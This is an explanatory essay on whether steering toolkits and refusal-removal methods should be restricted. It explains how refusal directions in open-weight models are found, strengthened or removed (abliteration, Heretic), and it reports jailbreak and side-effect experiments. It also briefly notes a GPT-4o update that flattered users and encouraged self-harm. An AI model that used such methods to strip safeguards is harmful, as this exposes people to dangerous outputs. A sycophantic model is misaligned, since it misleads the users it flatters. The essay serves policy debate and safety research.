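# Should Open Alignment and Steering Toolkits Be Treated as Dual-Use Technology?

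## Steering toolkits, open-weight models and the meanings of "dual-use"

Steering toolkits are free software libraries that change how an AI language model behaves by editing either the model itself or its internal activity while it runs. Researchers use them to study models and to make them safer, for example by making a model refuse harmful requests more often. The same operations can weaken a model's refusals, which raises the question of whether anyone should restrict the publication of such methods, as the United States once restricted the export of encryption software. These edits require a copy of the model, so the toolkits matter mostly for models that anyone can download.

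### Open weights and trained refusals

A language model consists mainly of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send prompts through a website or a programming interface, or it can post the weights for download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls any model with downloadable weights "open-weight" and reserves "open source" for the rarer cases where the developer also releases things like training code and data on permissive terms.

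Some open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models. The larger is a 60.8 GiB file that runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, and the smaller is a 12.8 GiB file that runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Other open-weight models are much larger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and few individuals could run it at home. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world by parameter count.

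A model fresh from its main training run will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore add safety fine-tuning, which is further training that makes the model tend to refuse requests that appear harmful. The strength of this tendency varies a lot between models. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) tested a set of open-weight models on 450 harmful prompts. Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused 88.4% of them, while Hermes 2 Pro, which the group Nous Research built on a later Meta model, refused 19.3%.

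Companies that host their own models supplement refusals by filtering prompts and replies, watching for signs of abuse and cutting off customers. Few of these protections still work once a model has been downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who holds the weights can trivially disable any filter shipped with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, treats safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after release. That mitigation is weak, because Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

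A developer also cannot take back an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own computers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the old one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing over three million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped offering it, every existing copy would still work. Those copies run on other people's machines and send no data back, so the company cannot see what anyone does with them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier for many casual misusers, though not for anyone who kept a copy or can find one elsewhere.

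Any control a developer has over an open-weight model comes before release. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before access was broadened, and that the full weights were released last, only after the safety evaluations.

### How steering works

A model processes text through a stack of layers. Between layers, its working state for each word or word fragment is a list of numbers called an activation. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Steering changes activations while the model is writing, without changing its weights.

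Suppose someone wants a more formal tone. They collect pairs of replies to the same requests, one formal and one casual, run them all through the model, and record the activations at some layer. Then they average the formal activations, average the casual ones, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{formal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{casual}}$$

The result, $v$, is a direction: roughly, the way in which the model's internal state differs when the text is formal. From then on, whenever the model writes, the software intervenes at that layer and replaces the activation $h$ with

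$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the model's original activation, $v$ is the steering vector (a list of numbers as long as $h$), and $\alpha$ is a number that sets the strength of the steering. The next layer processes $h'$ as usual. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the prose towards formality, and a negative one pushes it towards slang. A value that is too small has no noticeable effect, and one that is too large makes the text incoherent, so users find a workable $\alpha$ and layer largely by trial and error.

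Lee and colleagues instead estimate $v$ with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the examples vary most. Guérand and Nguyen (2026), in *Topological Steering*, object to simple averaging because a behaviour such as refusal may correspond to several separate clusters of activations, which a single average would blur together. Their method identifies the clusters first, but they do not expect it to beat well-tuned versions of the simpler methods, so the plain formula remains a fair description of the technique.

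People often use steering for mundane tasks. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2025), a paper with code from Microsoft, uses steering vectors to make models follow instructions more closely, including several at once.

### Two toolkits from IBM

Adding a "refusal" direction to every activation has an obvious defect: the model starts refusing everything. Lee and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, built their library to fix this, and presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They add a switch to the formula:

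$$h' = h + f \cdot \alpha v$$

The software sets the switch $f$ by comparing the activation with a second direction, the condition vector, which represents a topic instead of a behaviour. If the similarity falls on the chosen side of a threshold, $f$ is 1 and steering applies. Otherwise $f$ is 0 and the model runs unchanged. Users can combine conditions, so that a model refuses any prompt that contains hate speech or asks for a legal opinion. They can also reverse a condition, so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions.

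On the 450 harmful prompts, conditional steering raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3%, while its refusal rate on 500 harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 2.4%. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 Chat went from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful set and from zero to 2.2% on the harmless one. This brings both models' refusal rates close to Llama 2 Chat's without retraining. The test favored the method, though, because the condition vector came from machine-written prompts in the same 45 categories of harm that the test set covers. The paper reports that the library can also remove refusals in chosen categories.

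A demonstration accompanying the method, *CAST*, by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, illustrates it better than the percentages do. Hermes 2 Pro receives eight requests, four of them about law. With the refusal direction always on, the model apologises and declines to write a short story about a cat. When steering is conditional on a request being about law, the model writes the story as it did without steering and resists only the four legal requests. But some of the refusals are garbled, and a harmless request for a story about a dog narrowly avoided refusal, scoring 0.0394 against a threshold of 0.038.

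The second toolkit is much broader. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM library that puts many steering methods behind one interface. It appeared in March 2026, and Miehling and colleagues presented it at the Association for Computational Linguistics meeting that July. They sort methods into four groups by where in the model the user intervenes. In the table, $p_\theta(x)$ stands for the replies that a model with weights $\theta$ tends to give to a prompt $x$. The last column applies each group to the formal-tone example.

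| Place | What the user changes | Notation | Getting a more formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The prompt, through an adapter $\sigma$ | $p_\theta(\sigma(x))$ | Put two formal letters in front of the request |
| Structure | The weights or the architecture | $p_{\theta'}(x)$ | Fine-tune the model on formal correspondence |
| State | The activations $a$, during the run | $p_\theta^{a}(x)$ | Add the formality direction at one layer |
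| Output | How the software picks words from the model's predictions, $d$ | $d(p_\theta)(x)$ | Favour formal continuations as the text grows |

The third row is steering in the usual research sense. IBM's documentation uses the word more broadly, for "any deliberate action to change a model's behavior". That includes ordinary prompting, so a regulation that used this definition would cover everyday chatbot users.

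The library also lets users chain several methods into one "pipeline" and measure the side effects. In one worked example, Miehling and colleagues make a small Qwen model pay more attention to the instructions in its prompt. Beyond a certain steering strength, the replies get worse and the model follows instructions less well. Another example makes a Llama 2 model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with whatever opinion the user has just expressed. The software carries an Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use, alter and redistribute it, including commercially. Miehling and colleagues list ten other libraries and tools for working on a model's internal states.

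### What "dual-use" means

In everyday speech, something is dual-use if people can use it for good or harm. Bengio and colleagues use the term this way when they write that features that benefit medicine or research can also be used to do harm. Steering toolkits clearly fit this definition, and Miehling and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that a tool for controlling models exposes those models to misuse by the tool's users. But the definition is so broad that it also covers compilers and search engines.

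Export law uses "dual-use" for items with both civil and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut turbine blades for airliners and fighter jets. Governments control these items through export licences, which permit an exporter to send a particular item to a particular destination or recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules for dual-use goods, software and technology, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

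A third meaning comes from research policy, mainly in the life sciences, where "dual-use" describes knowledge that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The standard example is an experiment that shows how to make a virus spread more easily. Such knowledge counts as dual-use whether or not it has a military use.

A toolkit can be dual-use in one of these senses and not in another. AI Steerability 360 is dual-use in the everyday sense, but the case is thin in the export-law sense. An army could certainly use the library to adjust a chatbot, but it could also use a spreadsheet, and regulators would probably want a more specific military application. Whether the library is dual-use in the research-policy sense depends on how one reads the word "directly". The library contains no facts about pathogens or explosives, and to do serious harm with it a person would also need a model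 that contains dangerous knowledge, and usually materials and practical skill. But if a model does contain such knowledge, its refusal may be the last barrier to a user obtaining it, and one can argue that a tool that removes the refusal is direct enough. On that argument, the same unchanged library could fall outside the definition while open-weight models contain little dangerous knowledge and inside it once they contain more.

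### Four things a rule might cover

"Restricting steering methods" could mean restricting any of four objects, and they differ in who can use them and how much skill it takes.

Lee and colleagues' paper gives the formula, the data sources and the settings. Because the core operation is a single addition, a competent programmer could write a working version from the text alone. A rule that covered software but exempted papers would leave the method available to people with that skill.

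Another is a general toolkit, such as either of IBM's. It can adjust many behaviours, including refusal, and nothing in the code separates harmful uses from harmless ones.

A tool built only to remove refusals may use the same mathematics as a general steering toolkit. The two differ in purpose and packaging, so a rule aimed at refusal-removal tools has to define a purpose, which is harder than defining a mechanism. Packaging matters because it lowers the skill required. Tse and colleagues place "ordinary users" at the bottom of their ranking of possible misusers. These users never touch a model's weights and depend on published jailbreaks (prompts that get round a refusal) and other off-the-shelf bypass tools.

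The last is a modified model, a copy of an open-weight model that someone has put through refusal removal and reposted, often labelled "abliterated" or "uncensored". People who download it need no steering software. Tse and colleagues consider this route more important than any single class of misuser, because one capable team can do the work once and everyone else can run the result.

IBM's *CAST* demonstration includes a ready-made refusal vector for Hermes 2 Pro, a small data file that doesn't fit the categories of paper, program or model. Anyone drafting a rule would have to decide how to classify such files.

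## Three views on restricting publication

Most public statements about refusal removal concern open weights or modified models, and few people have taken a position on steering toolkits. This makes it easy to credit people with views they haven't expressed. A security executive who calls modified models dangerous may be content for IBM to publish its libraries, and a company that defends open weights may still dislike software built only to remove refusals.

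The positions fall roughly into three groups. Supporters of the restriction view would limit publication of alignment and steering methods, or at least of ready-made software that implements them. Supporters of the free-publication view would let anyone publish papers and toolkits, and some would let anyone publish modified models too. Supporters of the downstream view would also leave the methods unrestricted, but would regulate modified models, the sites that host them and the companies that sell access to them.

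### Restricting the methods

The argument for restriction starts from how little skill it now takes to remove a model's refusals. Noam Schwartz runs Alice, an AI security company that tests models for their developers. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he said that the work used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do it. One reason is Heretic, a free program that automates the process. The law firm Akerman notes that the underlying research has been public since 2024, but that Heretic removed the need for specialist knowledge.

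If that is right, a restriction would have the most effect if it applied to finished tools, since Tse and colleagues' "ordinary users" depend on them. So in the most defensible form of the view, the mathematics would stay in print, but developers would withhold working code or share it only with vetted researchers. The restrictions would probably be stricter for Heretic than for a general library like AI Steerability 360.

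Publication is also hard to undo. Copies of a program spread quickly, and a developer who regrets releasing it can delete only the original. Open weights are also hard to recall, which adds to the risk, because a toolkit released this year may work on a far more capable model released next year. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article about a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, calls the release of open-weight models potentially "catastrophically irreversible", on the ground that people can probably remove the safeguards from all of them.

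A supporter of restriction can argue from this that wrongly permitting a method is worse than wrongly restricting one. A government can lift a restriction on a method that turns out to be harmless, having only delayed some research, but it has no comparable remedy if it permits a method that turns out to be dangerous. While the size of the harm is unknown, it seems prudent to avoid the mistake that nobody can correct. This argument is much stronger for unpublished methods. The basic technique has been in print since 2024, so a restriction now could only slow down improvements to it or make the existing tools harder to find.

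The growing ability of open models to carry out cyberattacks has made the issue more urgent. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in Barcelona in November 2026 that open-weight models were almost as good as the best closed ones. As a result, he said, "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he later called modified models "certainly problematic". Anthropic, which sells access to its closed model Claude, had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 in September. Its researchers thought it likely that both state and non-state actors would use such models "to cause real-world harm", according to *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026). As models become more capable, their refusals prevent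 more harm, so a tool that removes those refusals can do more damage.

In these remarks, however, nobody called for limits on publishing steering methods. Schwartz described a change, and also said that models without safeguards have legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research. Kurtz was talking about modified models, and his company had signed an industry letter defending open weights. Anthropic complained about a model with weak safeguards.

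Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman from Tennessee, came closer to discussing tools. After researchers demonstrated modified models to members of the House of Representatives, he said he was frightened by how readily available "some of this content or software" was. He described it as being on "kind of the black market", but WYSU points out that people download it from Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, which are public websites. Many people accept the premises of the restriction view, but it has few visible advocates.

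### Leaving publication free

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, is one of the few people on any side of the debate who discuss a toolkit. He calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". He compares AI models to search engines, which process and retrieve information for whoever asks, and sees criminal use as a consequence of models being tools.

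The argument applies even more easily to steering methods than to models. The core of a steering toolkit is a simple addition written in code. A ban on publishing it looks a lot like a ban on explaining some linear algebra, and in the United States it could conflict with constitutional protection for speech. The best reply is that people can run a program without understanding it, which makes it different from an explanation. This reply supports restricting Heretic more than it supports restricting a paper.

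Weidmann also objects that a "very small set of entities", the large AI companies, decides what a model may say. Restrictions on refusal removal would not bind those companies in any important way, since whoever trains a model can also train a version that does not refuse. A government could presumably obtain one too, but everyone else would have to accept the refusals. In his view, letting only the powerful have unrestricted models "will lock in power structures forever", so leaving refusals in place is not neutral because it already favours someone. One can accept this argument and still want some limits, for instance on help with building a biological weapon.

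The claim that defenders need open models has much broader support. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The updated version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Google. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the letter after the first group had signed and that Anthropic did not sign it. Wright says Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote the letter after news reports that the Trump administration might ban the use of Chinese open models inside the United States.

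The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that relying on closed models is also dangerous, because intruders can breach them, outsiders may be unable to see them fail, and a few providers become single points of failure. Open weights, they argue, let many independent researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories ask policymakers to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" and to avoid premature restrictions that would drive innovation overseas.

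None of this mentions steering or refusal removal. The closest passage is about distillation, which means using one model's outputs to help train another. Some companies use distillation to copy a competitor's model, but many others use it for ordinary development. The signatories ask governments to address unlawful copying with targeted rules and leave the technique alone. The same reasoning would seem to cover steering, which is also a general technique with some harmful uses. But the signatories don't make that argument themselves, and a company could sign the letter and still favour limits on a tool like Heretic. IBM's position is unusually clear, because it signed the letter and also publishes the two toolkits described earlier.

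Defending refusal removal takes a further argument beyond the case for open weights. A defender who wants to simulate an attack needs a model that will write one, and a model trained to refuse may not. Abliteration.ai, a start-up that sells access to modified models, relies on this argument. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, its co-founder, who goes by Devon, wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible" by modelling bad actors. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research consortium, told WYSU that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Even Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 depended partly on refusal removal, because its researchers modified a copy of the model to test what it would do without refusals.

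Hugging Face had a related problem in July 2026 while responding to an attack on its own systems. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that a commercial model refused to help and the company turned to an open-weight one. This supports access to open weights more directly than it supports refusal removal, but it does show that a refusal can delay a defender during an emergency.

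Attackers benefit from the same access. In October 2026 researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, and developers rushed to repair their systems. That week Abliteration.ai launched a cheaper model, which it advertised to "defenders". Wright (2026) pointed out in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* that defenders might not be the only customers, and called for more constraints on access. Which side gains more from wide access probably depends on who adopts the models faster and how long repairs take, so a general appeal to "defenders" does little to answer the question.

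Supporters of free publication can also argue that restrictions would be futile, since several of the models that cause the most concern, including GLM-5.3 and the Kimi series, come from Chinese developers. An American rule would not stop anyone abroad from publishing a toolkit, and people in the United States could download it. Weidmann told WYSU that he was working to keep Heretic publicly available in case sites like Hugging Face take down modified models. If enough people do the same, a ban would mostly affect researchers and companies that obey the law.

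Both camps have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and its purchase of Hugging Face gives it an interest in hosting them. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones. Wright argues that fears about open weights have at least as much to do with winning the AI race inside the United States as with safety. These interests are a good reason to check each company's claims against independent evidence, but they don't make either side wrong.

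### Controlling what people build

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts one of the main arguments against restriction, that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he objects to mass distribution. He told Stokel-Walker that a public collection of modified models is "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and suggested that there might need to be "some conversations" with Hugging Face. This mild proposal concerns only hosting.

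Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was more alarmed and had a different target. When Abliteration.ai began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals, he objected that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, also reports his alarm that American technology was helping people to develop and run such models. He could have meant chips, cloud services or software, but he did not mention published methods in that remark.

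Tech Against Terrorism proposes a fuller programme in *Guardrails Under Test*. It calls for legal obligations that extend to inference providers, the companies that run models on their own servers for paying customers, and for developers to test how well a model's refusals withstand removal before they release its weights. The organization explicitly rejects reading this as a case against open weights, which it values for cost, privacy and the independence they give to countries without a leading AI laboratory. The testing proposal would put a duty on model developers and would not restrict toolkits. Developers would in fact need toolkits, because testing whether refusals survive removal requires trying to remove them.

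On the downstream view, most people who want a model without refusals will not edit one themselves. They will download a finished copy or pay a company to run it because, as Tse and colleagues observed, one capable team can do the work for everyone else. A hosting site or paid service usually has a legal address and a bank account, so a regulator can find it. Regulating these sites and services would reach many casual misusers without requiring researchers to ask permission before publishing a paper.

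The approach suits the largest models best. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many to run on home hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* describes this as a logistical barrier that falls once someone with enough servers offers a stripped version to the public. That provider is the obvious one to regulate, and Abliteration.ai's practice suggests that regulating providers is feasible. A spokesperson told Wright that the company's models will not generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. If a company can impose those limits on a model it advertises for its willingness to answer, a law could require it to impose others.

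Small models are harder to restrict, because they can run on a laptop without a provider. A service can also move to a country with permissive laws, a possibility that *Guardrails Under Test* itself raises. Somebody also has to decide which modified models are unacceptable. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a person can remove a model's refusals without any of those purposes.

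Supporters of downstream control also have to decide whether Heretic counts as a method or as something built from one. If it is a method, it stays unrestricted, and anyone with a suitable computer can use it to replace a model that a hosting site deletes. Otherwise, the rules cover published software after all, and the position comes close to the narrow form of the restriction view. None of the statements by Woodward, McGuire or Tech Against Terrorism resolves this. It may be the most important ambiguity in the debate, because the arguments about skill and the arguments about speech both apply with some force to a purpose-built tool.

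### What researchers say about their own methods

Researchers who publish on steering often acknowledge the risk but give little guidance on what to restrict. Miehling and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that users could misuse their toolkit, which anyone can download. In *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents*, Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues (2026) conclude that their results have implications for the safety and governance of open-weight releases. They therefore locate the problem in the release of models and leave open what should happen to the published technique.

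Andrew Arditi helped establish the scientific basis for refusal removal. In 2024 he and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether the model refused a request. When asked about modified models on a hosting site, he told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn". That remark doesn't show that he supports restricting papers like his own.

These researchers all published, so in practice they judged publication acceptable. That is weak evidence about the right policy, because academics advance their careers by publishing, and anyone who withheld a method for safety reasons would probably not have written a paper saying so.

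### Five questions on which the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, so someone could reasonably change their view after learning more. Values matter too, especially on Weidmann's point about power, but most of the disagreement is over the following five questions.

1. **Reversibility.** Can anyone undo the publication of a method, and can anyone undo the effects of restricting it? The case for caution assumes that only the first is impossible. If a restriction drives researchers abroad or leads them to abandon a field, lifting it later may not bring them back. The answer may also differ between a method that is already public and one that is not.

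2. **Marginal effect.** How much harm exists with a toolkit that would not exist without it? If a misuser can get the same result from a jailbreak, from fine-tuning or from a modified model that someone else has already made, restricting toolkits achieves little. Weidmann's comparison with search engines raises a similar question about the models themselves. *Guardrails Under Test* answers that small amounts of help and encouragement add up over a long conversation, even when none of the information is secret.

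3. **Loss to defenders.** What would safety researchers and security teams be unable to do under a restriction? A licensing scheme for vetted users might preserve most of the benefit if a few large institutions do most of the useful work. It would preserve much less if, as the industry letter's signatories believe, security depends on many separate teams being able to examine and test models.

4. **The cryptography record.** The United States spent years trying to control the spread of encryption software, which was also a combination of published mathematics and freely copied code. If those controls failed or made ordinary users less secure, that counts against restricting steering methods. How much it counts depends on whether the two technologies are alike in the respects that mattered.

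5. **Enforceability.** Whom could a rule actually bind? A company that sells access to a modified model is easier to reach than an anonymous programmer in another country. The downstream view depends on this difference being large. If modified models spread just as easily without well-known hosts and paid services, it loses most of its advantage over the restriction view, and both would have to show that making access somewhat harder is worth the cost.

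## Whether a tool that strengthens refusals can also weaken them

People on both sides of the debate assume that steering software that can make a model more cautious can also make it less cautious. In an idealised model, this follows from simple arithmetic. Real models are messier, and some refuse less often after steering that wasn't meant to affect refusal.

### A refusal score in two dimensions

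Suppose a model's activations contained two numbers instead of thousands, and that researchers had found a "refuse" direction, $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. The model's refusal score is the extent of its activation $h$ along that direction. To get it, multiply the matching entries and add the results. If a suspicious request produces the activation $(2, 1)$, the score is

$$s = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$$

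Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score passes 3, so that it would answer this request. Now someone steers along $r$ with a strength of 2:

$$h' = (2, 1) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, 2.6)$$

$$s' = 0.6 \times 3.2 + 0.8 \times 2.6 = 4.0$$

The score has doubled, and the model refuses. Because $r$ has length 1, the score changes by exactly the steering strength. The strength can also be negative, which lowers the score.

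*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) warns that its own safety directions could also be used to weaken refusals. It recommends additional safeguards, such as checks on what the model writes, but users of an open-weight model can switch those off.

Unlike the toy model, real models have no sharp threshold, and their later layers can amplify, cancel or distort whatever steering adds. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether behaviour is as reversible as the arithmetic.

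### One direction or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran the main early test in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that largely governed refusal. By intervening on it, they could make a model answer harmful requests it normally refused, or refuse harmless ones. When they induced refusal in Google's Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, it declined, saying yoga could be dangerous.

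The effect varied a lot between models. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the intervention produced harmful answers 78% to 84% of the time in three Qwen models, but only 4% to 23% of the time in three Llama 2 models. Under a second set of test conditions, the Llama 2 figures rose to between 61% and 80%. Arditi and colleagues took their results as evidence that safety training was brittle.

Later research has complicated this account without overturning it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two revisions from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed its refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language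 Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of vague requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Each category has its own direction, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on AI Steerability 360, asked how many directions it takes to control refusal. They count a behaviour as one-dimensional if a single direction can reliably both induce and suppress it, and adding more directions barely helps. In Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, refusals that came from safety training met this standard, but refusals in general did not. Several different directions worked about equally well on the safety-trained refusals. When an instruction told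 the model to decline every request, even five directions together could not control the behaviour reliably, and in the Qwen model the attempt made the text less coherent.

The study covered only two small models, with about 50 prompts per condition, so its result isn't conclusive. But if it holds for larger models, it is a problem for developers, since the refusals that matter most for preventing misuse would also be the easiest to change.

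Steering may be able to weaken refusals partly because of how developers train them. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links the simple structure of refusal to that training, and reports that training on more varied refusals can make removal less effective. If so, a steering method could remain reversible in principle but have less effect on future models.

### Models with a different architecture

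All the models in the 2024 study were transformers, the design behind most well-known language models. Transformers relate each word to earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, while some newer models carry information forward in a running memory instead. If refusal directions depended on attention, neither the safety tools nor the misuse would work on these newer models.

Refusal directions seem to carry over between model designs. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) took the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 8B and translated it into the internal representations of Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention. Removing that direction raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 44.0%, while a random direction gave 9.0%. In Zamba2, a hybrid of the two designs, the rate rose from 8.9% to 93.3% at the more responsive of the two places they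 tried, against 22.8% for a random direction. The result was less clear for RWKV-6, a recurrent model, where the rate reached 54.7% with the refusal direction but also 32.3% with a random one.

Steering with refusal directions can also defend a model against jailbreaks. On Falcon-Mamba, it cut the success rate of one common type of jailbreak from 98.0% to 5.0%. Role-play jailbreaks were harder to stop, and their success rate fell from 81.5% to 30.0%.

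In their ethics statement, Bosco and Srinivasan describe their method as "symmetric by construction", because a defender and an attacker need to find the same place in the model. This is a stronger claim than saying that someone could misuse the work, because it implies that the part of the research most valuable for defence is also the most valuable for attack. Leaving out a few sensitive details would therefore not separate the two uses.

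### Losing refusals by accident

The toy model also shows how steering for another purpose could affect refusals. A "formal tone" vector of $(0.8, -0.6)$ is at right angles to $r$, so adding it leaves the refusal score unchanged. But if the vector were $(0.6, -0.8)$, each unit of steering would lower the score by 0.28. The user would get more formal prose, but probably wouldn't notice that the model had also become slightly less cautious.

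In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two ordinary goals on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B: making the model refuse fewer harmless requests and making it write in JSON, a format for structured data. Both worked. Gemma's refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and Llama 2's rate of valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%.

On 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak, steering for compliance raised Llama 3's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. That is a bad trade, since the unsteered model had refused only 2% of harmless requests. Steering for JSON output raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from zero to 11.5%, a smaller but more surprising increase, because a data format has no obvious connection with safety. Steering also helped attackers who could only send prompts. An automated jailbreak's success rate against Llama 2 rose from 77% to 95% after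 compliance steering and to about 89% after JSON steering.

Lee and colleagues designed the method behind IBM's first toolkit mainly to add refusals selectively. Xiong and colleagues used the same method to build their compliance direction, which is direct evidence that a method for strengthening refusals can also weaken them. It also shows that the person who steers a model need not be the one who misuses it. A company could steer its own hosted model for good reasons and leave its customers with weaker safeguards.

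In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in 1,000 random directions and tested them on 100 harmful prompts. On average, Llama 3 8B complied 17% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 10% of the time. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which match a recognisable idea, such as France. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards concepts the autoencoder had identified, it complied 11% of the time on average.

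The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised harmful compliance from zero to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt, and that steering towards harmless concepts added another 2 to 4 percentage points. The abstract of the conference version gives a range of 1% to 13% for random steering and calls the potential for harm from harmless concepts "comparable". Both versions report that steering can break refusals by accident, but the claim that meaningful directions are more harmful than random ones looks uncertain.

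### How much the overlap explains

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether overlap with the refusal direction explains these side effects. The researchers steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then measured how often simple jailbreaks succeeded. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

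A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally weakened refusals, but steering towards coordination with other AIs strengthened them. So did steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights, which also made models refuse more harmless requests. Overlap predicted the effect much better. For one type of jailbreak, it explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, though only 2% in the smallest. The larger Qwen models were also more sensitive to overlap than the smaller ones, which is concerning if the pattern continues in still larger models.

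Overlap may not be the whole cause of the side effect. When Li and colleagues removed it from steering vectors, the average change in jailbreak success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild what the researchers removed.

The experiments with random directions suggest that overlap is not the only cause. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/64 with any particular direction, which seems too small to account for double-digit rates of harmful compliance. A plausible explanation is that overlap accounts for most of the differences between ordinary steering vectors, but that a strong enough push in almost any direction can also disrupt whatever produces refusals.

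### Attempts to repair steering vectors

*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting an existing steering vector. The software searches for a new vector that makes the model behave like the steered version on harmless prompts and like the unsteered version on harmful ones. The search needs 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, steering for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or shutdown, raised harmful compliance from 28.7% to 45.0%. Adjusting the vector brought harmful compliance below its original level and kept the intended effect. The method was less successful at making refusal steering more selective. An ordinary refusal vector cut the same model's harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut full answers to harmless requests that merely sounded risky from 56.3% to 38.4%. Adjusting that vector raised full answers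 to 61.3%, but also raised harmful compliance to 27.5%, reversing most of the safety gain. Users also have to repeat the procedure for every new vector.

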